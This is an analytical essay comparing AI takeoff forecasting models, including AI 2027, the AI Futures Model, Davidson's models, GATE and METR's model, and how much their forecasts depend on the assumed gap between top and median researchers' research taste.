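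Kokotajlo and Lifland choose a figure of about 10, saying that a vastly larger human population, such as a thousand or a million Earths, would include someone whose taste was about ten times better than today's best, roughly the level of a SIAR. Their own lognormal curve gives much less. If today's best researcher is the best of 1,000, then the best from a thousand Earths is the best of a million, at 4.75 SDs above the median, and the best from a million Earths is the best of a billion, at 6.0 SDs. With a top-to-median ratio of 3.25, those two people would be about 1.9 and 3.0 times as good as today's best (own calculation). Reaching a factor of ten would take about 10^17 Earths.

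A million Earths would be enough only if taste rose by a factor of 2.2 per SD, which would make the best researcher in a thousand worth about 12 median ones instead of 3.25. So either the population argument or the survey's ratio must be wrong, unless taste rises faster per SD beyond the human range.

The remaining factor of 100, from a SIAR to the limit, comes from the idea that possible humans are a tiny fraction of possible minds. An AI could have a larger brain, a different architecture or a better learning algorithm, and the human brain has known inefficiencies. These are good reasons to expect some headroom, but they don't imply any particular number. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

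Designing more informative experiments also couldn't produce a 1,000-fold gain by itself. If a researcher is 98.7% sure how a yes-or-no experiment will turn out, running it yields about 0.1 bits of information on average. No yes-or-no experiment can yield more than 1 bit, so better design could improve on this one by a factor of ten at most. The rest of the gain would have to come from asking questions that matter more. This is possible, since one test of a new architecture may be worth thousands of tests that tune an old one. But it requires the best humans to have missed many important questions.

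At some point the comparison with humans may stop making sense. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems eventually to make discoveries that humans would never make, however long they worked. The AI's speed advantage on those discoveries would be infinite, and they say they aren't sure how to handle this. A multiplier such as 1,000,000 may then be a loose average of domains where AI is 1,000 times faster and domains where humans would never succeed.

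### What the survey of 12 people can support

Lifland replies to Kwa that the AI Futures Model caps research taste, so in practice taste grows more slowly than the exponential. He adds that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range, and cites the survey of 12 people, which found ratios of 1.01 and 0.95, close to the 1 that a lognormal curve gives.

The cap doesn't do much to answer Kwa's question, which is about the levels of taste that matter on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If the limits of intelligence usually slow the takeoff to ASI only a little, they must usually be well above those levels, and the model must still be using something close to the exponential there.

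Another weakness of the survey is that very different curves give similar values within the human range. The table compares three curves that all give the best researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.70. The first is the plain lognormal. The second is an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 10 times the median. The third assumes that taste is lognormal among AI researchers worldwide and that the company hires only from the top 1%. All the figures are calculated rather than measured.

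| Position among the company's researchers | Plain lognormal | Ceiling at 10 | Selective hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90th percentile | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 9.3 SDs (SIAR) | 51 | 9.4 | 260 |
| Lifland's ratio of rates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.08 |

The last row compares the factor by which taste rises per SD in the top tenth with the factor for the whole top half. If Lifland compared the logarithms of these factors instead, the ratios would be 1.00, 0.93 and 1.19.

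At the 90th percentile, the first two curves differ by about 5%. Twelve people's guesses about how good their colleagues are are too imprecise to distinguish curves that close together, yet one curve implies that a SIAR has 51 times the median researcher's taste and the other implies 9.4 times. On the curve with a ceiling, no AI could be three times as good as the best human at choosing experiments.

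Selective hiring fits the survey less well, but there is independent reason to take it seriously. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat abilities within a company as lognormal, but concede that they might not be, because companies try to hire people above some cutoff. They take salaries as a sign that the worst researcher is much closer to the median than the best one is. They left this effect out for lack of time. Including it would strengthen their case for headroom, because the small gap between the median and the best would then come from a narrow slice of a much wider distribution. With their ratio of 3.25, it would make the best researcher from a million Earths about 5.5 times as good as today's best, up from 3.0 but still short of 10.

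### Standard deviations based on rank

An SD usually measures a difference in some quantity. If a club's runners average 5 metres per second with an SD of 1, a cyclist travelling at 14 metres per second is 9 SDs above the average. No runner will ever be that fast, but the statement still makes sense because speed has its own unit.

Research taste has no such unit, so the AI Futures Project converts researchers' ranks into SDs. The best researcher in a thousand gets the same number of SDs whether she is slightly or vastly better than the next person. This makes the distribution of SDs a bell curve by construction. The only real claim about ability comes in the next step, where the developers assume that each SD multiplies the value of experiments by the same factor. Their evidence for that assumption does not extend beyond the best human.

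Rank also stops working for an AI better than any human who could exist. Such an AI would beat 100% of the imagined researchers, however many were sampled, and no finite number of SDs corresponds to 100%. In the same way, the cyclist's rank among runners would put him infinitely far above the average. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that most possible minds lie outside the human range, an AI slightly beyond that range would have the same rank as one far beyond it.

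In practice, the model avoids this problem by assuming that each doubling of effective compute adds a fixed number of SDs to an AI's taste. At the median slope of about 0.41 SDs per doubling, a SIAR needs roughly 40,000 times the effective compute of an AI with the best human's taste (arithmetic). "9.3 SDs" therefore mostly describes an amount of effective compute. This definition is workable, but it gives no reason to expect an AI with that much more effective compute to choose experiments 14 times better than the best human does.

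### The best of how many?

The number of SDs between the best researcher and the median also depends on the size of the population. If the researcher worth 3.7 median ones is the best of 100 instead of the best of 1,000, she is only 2.33 SDs above the median, and each SD multiplies taste by about 1.75 instead of 1.53 (arithmetic). A SIAR is worth 51 median researchers in both cases, because it is defined as three times as far above the median as the best human. That distance is 7.0 SDs if the best human is the best of 100 and 9.3 SDs if she is the best of 1,000. But an AI at exactly 9 SDs would be worth about 158 median researchers in the first case and 45 in the second. This matters for takeoff forecasts because AI in the model gains a set number of SDs as effective compute grows.

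The developers recognise this problem when they define ASI, which has to exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The best person in a large profession is further from the median than the best person in a small one, so a definition based on each profession's actual members would set different standards for different jobs. ASI would have to reach 7.0 SDs in a profession with 100 members and 14.3 in one with a million (arithmetic). The developers therefore imagine that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. They don't make a similar adjustment for the SIAR, which they compare with the staff of a single AI company.

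### Taste as comparing more options

A ratio measures how much better someone's choices are but doesn't show why. Knowing what skilled researchers do differently would help in judging whether AI can keep doing more of it.

Lifland built one such explanation into a simulation in early 2024. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with a randomly drawn value and times for design, programming, running and analysis. Ten research teams choose from the pool, and each can run up to three experiments at once. A team's taste is the number of experiments it can compare before choosing one. The team draws that many at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain in algorithmic efficiency per unit of working time.

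Suppose these scores are lognormal, with a typical (median) score of 1. The best of T options scores below some level only if all T of them do, so the typical score of the best option is

$$v(T) = e^{\sigma \Phi^{-1}\left(0.5^{1/T}\right)},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile into SDs and $\sigma$ measures how much experiments differ in value. With $\sigma = 1$, about one experiment in six is at least 2.7 times as good as the typical one. Comparing two options instead of one then raises the typical score from 1 to 1.7, and comparing 16 instead of 8 raises it from 4.0 to 5.6. Each doubling of T helps less than the one before.

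The table shows the calculated number of options a team has to compare to match each level on the AI Futures Model's scale, if a median researcher picks at random.

| Value of the chosen experiment | Options needed, σ = 1 | Options needed, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (best human) | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 13.7 (one more jump) | 156 | 7 |
| 51 (SIAR) | 16,000 | 28 |

The extrapolation to 51 could be nearly impossible or fairly easy, depending on how much possible experiments differ in value (σ), which the surveys didn't ask about. If σ is 1, a SIAR has to compare more experiments than Lifland's pool contains, but if σ is 2, it has to compare only 28. The difficulty also depends on how many experiments the median researcher is assumed to compare. If she already compares ten and σ is 1, the best human has to compare about 280 to do 3.7 times better.

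The document's working notes also discuss measuring AI by its progress through the human range. It is unclear, according to the notes, what happens after an AI passes the best human, and they suggest counting how many copies of that human it can outdo. In this simulation, the copies could pool their options and run the best one. A SIAR would match about 2,300 copies of the best researcher under the narrower spread and about 12 under the wider one.

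That is encouraging for anyone who expects large gains from AI, because a company could run thousands of copies. But the simulated teams always pick their best option. Suppose instead that a team's estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true values on a logarithmic scale. With σ at 1, comparing seven options would typically raise the value of the team's choice 1.9-fold instead of 3.7-fold, and comparing 16,000 would raise it 7-fold instead of 51-fold. Better judgment can increase these gains, but only up to the 3.7-fold and 51-fold that a perfect ranking gives.

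The best experiments could also run out. Only about 100 of the 10,000 are in the top 1%, and ten teams running three each would get through them in four rounds. New results lead to new experiments, so a real pool refills, but perhaps more slowly than a SIAR would empty it. Random draws from a fixed list also leave out experiments that only a great researcher might think of.

### Taste as knowledge that goes stale

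If researchers learn taste from experiments and some of it goes out of date, they have to keep replenishing it. Another commenter on the December 2025 post describes taste this way, and adds that textbooks and conversations with experts can supply only part of it. The commenter also suspects that thinking longer about a plan soon stops helping until new results arrive.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for the extrapolation. Suppose a team learns $g$ useful lessons from each experiment, runs $X$ experiments a year, and loses a fraction $d$ of its lessons each year as they go out of date. Its stock of lessons settles at

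$$K = \frac{gX}{d}.$$

If the team runs 100 experiments a year, learns one lesson from each and loses 20% of its lessons annually, its stock levels off at 500 useful lessons. Suppose it then chooses experiments so well that the field moves three times as fast, and lessons go out of date three times as quickly. If limited compute still holds it to 100 experiments a year, its stock falls to about 167. To keep its old level of taste, it would have to learn three times as much from each experiment.

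In the AI Futures Model, taste doesn't depend directly on how many experiments a company runs. But if taste consists of accumulated lessons, it does depend on that number, and a company short of compute for experiments would also find it harder to improve its taste. More capable AI might still learn more from each result, so effective compute would still matter. However, a SIAR would make the field change quickly, and its advantage would have to last through those changes.

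AI systems would have a large advantage over human researchers in learning, because every copy of an AI could learn from all of a company's experiments, while a person knows the details of only a small share. If a researcher learns from 1% of the experiments and an AI learns from all of them, the AI gets 100 times her experience from the same compute. This could take AI well past the best human, but the gain comes only once, because an AI that already learns from every experiment can get more experience only when the company runs more.

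## What do Davidson's and Epoch's models use instead?

Tom Davidson and Epoch AI forecast takeoff without a top-to-median ratio because they count AI research labour in tasks or in workers. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023, AI speeds up research by taking over a growing share of its tasks. In his 2025 model with Tom Houlden, a smarter AI counts as a larger number of AIs of the old quality. Anyone making that conversion still has to judge how many old AIs a smarter one equals, and Davidson has used AI 2027's survey to check his own figure.

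### Tasks and copies in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson describes the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. In the median simulation, this takes about three years.

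The share of tasks that AI can perform depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to perform 20% of tasks would take 10^32 computing operations, and training it to perform all of them would take 10,000 times as many. He assumes that AI research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other tasks.

Automation then speeds up research in two ways. If AI takes over half of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the other half, which doubles output. The company can also run far more AIs than it has human staff, and this raises output further until the unautomated tasks hold it back. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, automating a share $x$ of the tasks multiplies output by somewhere between

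$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}.$$

Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The exact gain depends on how many copies the available compute can run. In software research, a shortage of compute for experiments can also limit the gain.

In Davidson's model, more research effort produces better software, with diminishing returns. He fits this relationship to historical data and estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research doubles software about 1.25 times. This number is an early version of r, the returns to research effort. He calls the historical data on software progress massively uncertain and his estimate of spending growth shaky.

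Davidson ranks seven parameters as most important for takeoff speed, and none of them represents researcher quality. They are the compute needed for full automation, the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation, the penalty for working in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, the bottleneck from unautomated tasks, and how far extra thinking time can replace training.

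Davidson's standard for full automation is AI that performs cognitive tasks as well as "a human professional". Once an AI chooses experiments that well, the task counts as automated, and choosing them better adds nothing in the model. A company whose AIs matched its median researcher could therefore meet the same standard as one whose AIs matched its best. Better software still helps after that point, but Davidson defines a doubling of software as having the same effect as a doubling of physical compute. Once AI can perform every task, better software therefore adds more AI labour of the same standard.

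Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AI reaches the professional standard, mainly because the company could increase its software research effort more than tenfold. He also says these AIs would be superhuman in some areas, need no sleep and perhaps think much faster than people. But he says the period after full automation was not his main focus.

Spending data may reflect some differences in quality. If companies pay a star 30 times as much as a colleague, a measure of research effort in dollars counts her as 30 colleagues, however much better she is. In his discussion of hardware, Davidson says he is forecasting "quality adjusted R&D inputs", so he doesn't treat every extra dollar as equally useful. Such an adjustment affects how quickly human research effort grows, but it doesn't raise AI's quality above the professional standard.

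The model comes closest to trading quality for quantity when it lets an AI make up for weaker training by thinking longer. In one of Davidson's examples, an AI whose training run was 10 times too small needs 100 times the thinking time to compensate. In another, an AI whose training run was 100 times too small does the work of one billion fully capable AIs, using compute that could have run 100 billion of them. These examples work out to different exchange rates: a tenfold increase in training is worth 100 times the running compute in the first and 10 times in the second. Both are illustrations rather than estimates, but Davidson and Houlden later needed a similar exchange rate for their whole model.

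### Turning smarter AI into more workers

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, begins where the earlier model's main forecast ends. It assumes an AI company has just replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It also assumes the company's compute stays constant, so all further progress comes from software.

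In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson had already used evidence about past improvements in AI software to argue that such a feedback loop could accelerate. The newer work estimates how fast and how large the resulting explosion would be.

With compute constant, the growth rate of software $S$ depends on the amount of AI labour $L$:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto L^{p}S^{-\beta}, \qquad L \propto S.$$

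The exponent $p$ measures how much extra workers help. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of workers makes research about 23% faster ($2^{0.3} \approx 1.23$). The gain is small because parallel researchers duplicate each other's work and because experiments also need compute. The parameter $\beta$, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder, has a median of 0.25.

Since labour grows in proportion to software, the growth rate is proportional to $S^{p-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $p > \beta$, or equivalently if $r = p/\beta > 1$. The medians give an $r$ of 1.2, well below AI 2027's starting value of about 4.

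The assumption that labour grows in proportion to software holds for an improvement that halves the cost of running an AI, because the company can then run twice as many copies. But the assumption also has to cover improvements that make each AI smarter. Davidson and Houlden measure these by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software.

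Davidson explains the reasoning with made-up numbers. In his example, raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation (SD) is as useful as tripling the number of researchers, and either change makes research 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that every further SD brings the same proportional gain. Six SDs would therefore make research about 11 times as fast (1.5⁶), and the model would count them as a 729-fold increase in workers (3⁶).

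Davidson accepts that one extraordinary researcher may outperform any number of average ones. His method compares only neighbouring levels of ability, where extra workers could more plausibly make up for lower ability, and links the comparisons into a chain. He says the model makes two unrealistic assumptions that he hopes roughly cancel out. It treats better AI as extra workers, and it assumes that extra workers keep helping at the same rate however many there are. The second assumption would be absurd for actual extra workers, but most of the model's "workers" represent better AI, which could plausibly keep helping.

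The crucial number is the exchange rate between training compute and copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training an AI with twice the effective compute is as useful as having four times as many copies, or two doublings. The toy machine-learning experiments they cite suggest about 1.7 doublings, and the studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments and settle on 2. The evidence is in *Part 3* of Davidson's 2023 report, among the additional appendices.

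With $p$ at 0.3, this means that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research

$$10^{2 \times 0.3} \approx 4$$

times as fast, even with the same number of AIs. Davidson gives the same figure of 4 for his median assumptions.

### How the conversion raises r

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images. In that data, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjust this figure in five ways.

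| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer-vision data) | 1.4 |
| Count the gain from training smarter AI | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for researchers having no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

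The first adjustment, the conversion, doubles the estimate. Every later step multiplies r by some factor or subtracts a fixed share of it, so leaving out the conversion would halve the final result to about 0.6 (arithmetic). The conversion therefore determines whether, at the median, software progress speeds up or slows down after full automation.

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden try to avoid the conversion by counting only reductions in running costs. They get an r of 1 to 2 and conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But they don't make the three downward adjustments at the bottom of the table. If those apply here too, they reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6 (arithmetic).

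In the simulations, r varies from 0.4 to 3.6, and progress accelerates at first in about 60% of cases. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits on a logarithmic scale (arithmetic), and progress slows from then on.

They estimate the initial speed-up from automation separately. In their economic model, 30 times as many workers make research 2.8 times as fast, and 30 times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of 15. Other methods, including calculations from the interviews and the compute poll behind AI 2027, give speed-ups between 10 and 28. They choose a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32. None of these estimates requires a top-to-median ratio, because the AIs are exactly as capable as the people they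 replace.

Overall, they forecast a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. They also roughly calculate about a 20% chance that the explosion is faster than the median scenario in AI 2027.

The gap between top and median researchers does appear in their description of the outcome. Citing Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, they say a million-fold increase in effective compute might produce AIs that exceed the top human expert by about three times the top expert's lead over the median expert. AI 2027 requires only twice the top expert's lead over the median for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). This comparison only illustrates the result, and changing the size of the human gap would not change the simulation.

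### Whether to use 2.5 or 6.25

Davidson later tested his figure of 4 against AI 2027's survey. He combined the survey's estimate of how much faster progress is with better researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute an AI needs to improve from the level of a worse human expert to that of a better one. He first found that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research only 1.5 times as fast.

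A reader pointed out that Davidson had used the wrong number from AI 2027. His spreadsheet used 2.5, the estimated gain from raising a real company's staff to the level of its best researcher. The reader said he should have used 6.25, the survey's ratio between a company where every researcher is as good as the best and one where every researcher is median. Davidson agreed and corrected the calculation, which now gives 2.2.

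The two results fit a simple formula. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute takes AI a fraction $c$ of the way from the median researcher to the best, measured on a logarithmic scale. Research then becomes $Q^c$ times as fast. With $c$ at about 0.43,

$$2.5^{0.43} \approx 1.5, \qquad 6.25^{0.43} \approx 2.2.$$

Since 6.25 is the square of 2.5, the corrected result is the square of the first one. With the same value of $c$, AI would need about 200 times as much effective compute to cover the whole gap (arithmetic), which matches the AI Futures Model's median settings.

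The larger number is right for this purpose because in Davidson's model AI has already replaced everyone, and when the company trains a better model, it replaces every worker with that model at once. AI 2027 took the square root of 6.25 to allow for the outstanding people a real company already employs.

The 6.25 ratio might also need to change, because it includes engineering skill as well as research taste. Once a company has plenty of coding labour, AI 2027 uses the survey's ratio for taste alone, 3.25, and the same reasoning could apply here.

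| Basis of the estimate | Gain in research speed from tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions | 4 |
| Survey ratio of 6.25 | 2.2 |
| Survey ratio of 3.25, for taste alone (arithmetic) | 1.7 |
| AI Futures Model, for taste alone (arithmetic) | 1.8 |

Part of the remaining disagreement arises because some of the extra compute in Greenblatt's estimate goes to more and faster copies. Davidson acknowledges that the gain might be larger than 2.2 if all the extra compute went to better quality, but he also says the discrepancy suggests he may have given too much weight to quality improvements.

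With the compute estimate unchanged, the survey would support a gain of 4 only if an all-best company worked about 25 times as fast as an all-median one (arithmetic). That is four times the survey's median answer, but it is also the square of the top of AI 2027's 90% range. The reader who found the mistake also thought 4 would fall within a 90% interval once the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. The survey is therefore evidence for a lower figure than Davidson's, but it doesn't rule Davidson's out.

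The correction also affects a plausibility test Davidson proposed. He noticed that the survey, combined with his other assumptions, implied that doubling effective training compute was less useful than running twice as many copies, which he thought was probably wrong. With $p$ at 0.3 and the first survey result of 1.5, doubling effective compute is worth only about 0.6 doublings of copies. With the corrected 2.2, it is worth 1.1, so better training is slightly more useful (arithmetic). Using 1.1 instead of 2 in the estimate of r would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.7.

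### GATE and METR's simpler model

GATE models the whole economy, and its outline does not separately include how good individual researchers are. *GATE* (2025) describes one module that links investment in AI to effective compute and another that links effective compute to the labour tasks AI can automate. Economic growth then feeds back into investment. Epoch AI describes this automation loop as the core of the model, with investment paying for the computation to train and run increasingly capable AI.

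The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, lists the same main parts. The development module tracks gains in hardware and software efficiency, and the economic part includes decisions about how much to invest and the costs of adjusting. A forecaster needs these for questions about economic growth, but in this outline an AI contributes through the tasks it can automate, so the difference between doing a research task competently and doing it brilliantly has no obvious role.

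METR's February 2026 model, by Thomas Kwa, has only eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It describes the period in which AI takes over research from people. Human researchers work only on tasks that AI can't yet do, so automating a fraction $f$ of the work concentrates the human labour $L$ on what remains:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}.$$

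Here $C$ is compute, and $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much labour and compute contribute. If AI automates 99% of the work, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. With Kwa's parameter ranges, this makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast if compute and software stay the same (arithmetic). Growth in compute has a larger effect on research output than growth in labour.

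AI never automates quite everything in this model, and better AI helps only by automating more of the remaining work. Kwa treats basic research taste as continuous with the planning in coding and leaves out more advanced taste. Modelling taste the way the AI Futures Model does would take about six extra parameters.

His median forecast is that AI will automate 99% of AI research in 2032. He doesn't offer the model as a takeoff forecast, and says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

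### Choosing between workers and quality

When quality is counted in workers, the number of workers that a top researcher is worth depends on how much extra workers help, which has nothing to do with her ability. Suppose that replacing every median researcher with a top one makes research 6.25 times as fast. At Davidson and Houlden's median value of $p$, a company of median researchers would need about 450 times as many people to match that speed. At the ends of their range for $p$, it would need 21 or about 200,000 times as many (arithmetic).

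They expect the best human researcher to be worth "much more than 30 average human researchers", which is easy to misread as far more extreme than the survey's ratio of 6.25. In their model, 30 times as many workers make research only 2.8 times as fast, so the survey's ratio implies an even larger number of workers.

The awkwardness does harm only when forecasters convert quality into workers using one $p$ and convert back using another. Davidson and Houlden estimate the exchange rate once, then vary $p$ from 0.15 to 0.6 in their simulations. If the exchange rate stays at 2, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research twice as fast when $p$ is 0.15 and 16 times as fast when $p$ is 0.6 (arithmetic). The simulations therefore use very different assumptions about how much quality speeds up research, although $p$ is supposed to describe only the returns to parallel work.

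The choice of unit also affects how a shortage of compute limits the gains. Davidson and Houlden assume that cognitive labour and compute can substitute for each other fairly easily, so adding workers always speeds up research by some amount. If the AI Futures Model converted taste into coding labour, its ceiling on the gains from coding would apply to taste too, and an AI with far better judgment might hardly speed up research. Measuring taste separately avoids that ceiling, but it assumes that better judgment can always get more out of the same compute.

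Worker units, however, let forecasters use data on what research has produced. Epoch AI could count computer-vision researchers and measure gains in training efficiency, whereas AI 2027's survey asked people about hypothetical companies. Past trends also reflect the work of teams that mixed average and outstanding people, so forecasters don't have to estimate how much each person contributed.

But those trends measure only how much more efficient AI training became as the number of human researchers grew, not how much faster a smarter AI would do the next round of research. Davidson and Houlden need the exchange rate to estimate that, and it affects r as much as any of their adjustments. The historical data also come from computer vision and need several corrections before they apply to an automated company. The top of the final range for r is nine times the bottom.

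A forecaster who distrusts surveys of researchers therefore has a reason to start from past trends, but still has to judge quality. The exchange rate could be more reliable than Q if good experiments measured it directly for AI research. For now, estimates of it depend on toy experiments and on studies of human productivity, and those studies raise much the same questions as comparisons between researchers.

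Both approaches also assume that each step in ability brings the same proportional gain. A reader suggested to Davidson that the gains might grow once AI passes the best human, because the first AI to reach a new level would find many ideas that were easy for it but nearly impossible for everyone before it. Davidson found the argument interesting and proposed looking for the same effect among people. If being the most capable brings an extra advantage, the best researcher should be further ahead of the tenth best than constant proportional gains imply.

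AI 2027's survey didn't ask how the best researcher compares with the tenth best, but a new survey could. If the best of 1,000 researchers is worth 6.25 median ones, a lognormal curve implies that she is worth about 1.6 times as much as the tenth best. Davidson suspects that respondents might instead give a ratio close to the one they gave between the best and the median. That would suggest that the returns to ability rise steeply near the top, and that both kinds of model underestimate what better AI could add.

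## How much do the forecasts change when the ratio changes?

In the models, the top-to-median ratio (Q) strongly affects how long the last stages of takeoff take, but it hardly affects when AI automates coding. The calculations below change only this ratio in each model and keep the other published inputs fixed. Publication records, citations and surveys are consistent with a ratio of roughly 2 to 6 for the value of chosen experiments and 2 to 17 for a company's total progress, so most of the calculations use ratios from 2 to 10. All the results are arithmetic on published parameters unless the text identifies them as simulation results.

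Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE and METR's simpler model don't contain the ratio, so their forecasts stay the same whatever it is.

### AI 2027

In Method 2, the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is proportional to the square root of the overall ratio. The multiplier is about 15 at a ratio of 2, 21 at 4, 26 at the surveyed 6.25 and 33 at 10. Raising the ratio fivefold, from 2 to 10, therefore raises the multiplier only 2.2-fold.

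The multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) changes much more with the ratio, because it depends on the square of the taste ratio. If the SAR's multiplier is 25, the SIAR's is 100 at a taste ratio of 2, about 260 at the surveyed 3.25 and 625 at 5.

Someone who revises the overall ratio would presumably revise the taste ratio too, so the next table keeps taste's share of the gap at nearly two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. It uses the median human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years for the three steps, and scales the gain in the last step in proportion to the others.

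| Overall ratio | Taste ratio | Superhuman coder to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.0 months | 10.7 months | 22.7 months | 39 months |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.2 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 15 months |
| 6.25 | 3.25 | 4.8 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 months | 2.3 months | 0.6 months | 7 months |

(The published median for the whole takeoff is about a year instead of 10 months, since medians of skewed distributions don't simply add up.)

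Lowering the ratio changes the forecast far more than raising it. Raising it from 6.25 to 10 shortens takeoff by about three months, but lowering it to 2 adds more than two years. Most of that delay comes in the last step, which would take the company 95 years with human researchers alone. With a ratio of 2, the SIAR initially speeds up this work only about 34-fold, instead of 250-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a ratio of 4 before their survey, which gives a takeoff of about 15 months, so the survey result shortened their forecast by about five months.

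These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how much work remains. Every run of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation uses the same multipliers, yet the 80% range for the last step alone extends from 0.01 years to more than 100. In the table, the same step takes between 0.05 and 1.9 years.

The table also depends on keeping the human-only years fixed. Someone who thinks top researchers are only twice as good as median ones might expect AI to close the gap quickly. If the returns to research effort are fixed instead, a smaller gap takes fewer doublings of effort. At a ratio of 2, humans would then need about 4 years, rather than 19, to get from an SAR to a SIAR, and the company would need just over two months. At a ratio of 10, humans would need about 29 years and the company about three and a half months.

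A lower ratio can make the SIAR arrive later or slightly sooner, depending on what else the forecaster believes. It also makes the SIAR a much weaker system, because the ratio sets the standard it has to meet. With an overall ratio of 2, the SIAR's taste is only 2.4 times as good as the best human's, compared with 19 times as good with a ratio of 10.

### The AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, the ratio affects $b$, the time each doubling of AI R&D uplift takes divided by the time the previous one took. The table below holds the taste slope fixed at about 0.41 standard deviations (SDs) per doubling of effective compute and β at 0.315, the values behind the published median.

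The last column gives the time from SAR to SIAR if only taste improves, with compute and coding held constant. The time at the default ratio is a made-up 12 months, so only the proportions matter.

| Ratio | b | SAR to SIAR, if 12 months at the default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 44 months |
| 3.25 | 1.33 | 16 months |
| 3.70 (default) | 1.21 | 12 months |
| 5.3 | 1.00 | 6 months |
| 6.25 | 0.94 | 4.5 months |
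| 10 | 0.82 | 2 months |

At a ratio of about 5.3, $b$ reaches 1 and the median case becomes a taste-only singularity. That ratio is within the range of 2 to 6 that other evidence allows for chosen experiments, so we can't tell from the evidence about human researchers whether the model's median case speeds up or slows down.

A different definition of "top" is enough to move $b$ across 1. If the researcher worth 3.7 median ones is at the 99th percentile instead of the 99.9th, each SD is worth more and $b$ falls to about 0.97. If the AI 2027 survey's ratio of 3.25 describes the best of a hundred researchers, $b$ is about 1.04, just on the slow side.

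Raising the ratio from 5 to 5.5 lowers $b$ from 1.02 to 0.98, which crosses the threshold for a singularity, but it shortens the time in the example only from 6.7 months to 5.7. Accelerating progress eventually gets far ahead of slowing progress, but a company needs only a few doublings of uplift to go from SAR to SIAR, too few for the gap to grow large.

$b$ compares one doubling with the next. It doesn't measure the takeoff time, which also depends on how long the first doubling takes and how many the company needs. The ratio affects both. An SAR has the taste of the best human, so a company full of them has 7.6 times the taste of today's staff at a ratio of 10, 3.4 times at the default and 2.0 times at a ratio of 2. On a logarithmic scale, this difference in starting speed accounts for a little under half of the spread in the table's last column, and the change in $b$ accounts for the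 rest.

### What a fixed slope assumes

Holding the slope fixed means assuming that AI rises through the ranks of human researchers at the same rate, however much those researchers differ in value. This makes sense if the slope comes from data on how quickly AI systems passed the median person and then the best person on various tests, because those data measure rank and don't depend on the value a forecaster assigns to each rank.

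The assumption makes less sense if the ratio is small because researchers are tightly bunched. An AI that improves at a given rate would then pass them more quickly. Suppose the value of AI taste doubles with every four doublings of effective compute, as the median settings imply, and that this rate doesn't depend on human researchers. Then $b$ is 1.21 at every ratio. With a ratio of 2, AI would go from the median researcher to the best in four doublings of effective compute instead of 7.6.

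The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, so the table likely overstates how much a revised ratio should change $b$. It would help to measure the value of AI taste directly instead of inferring it from human ranks.

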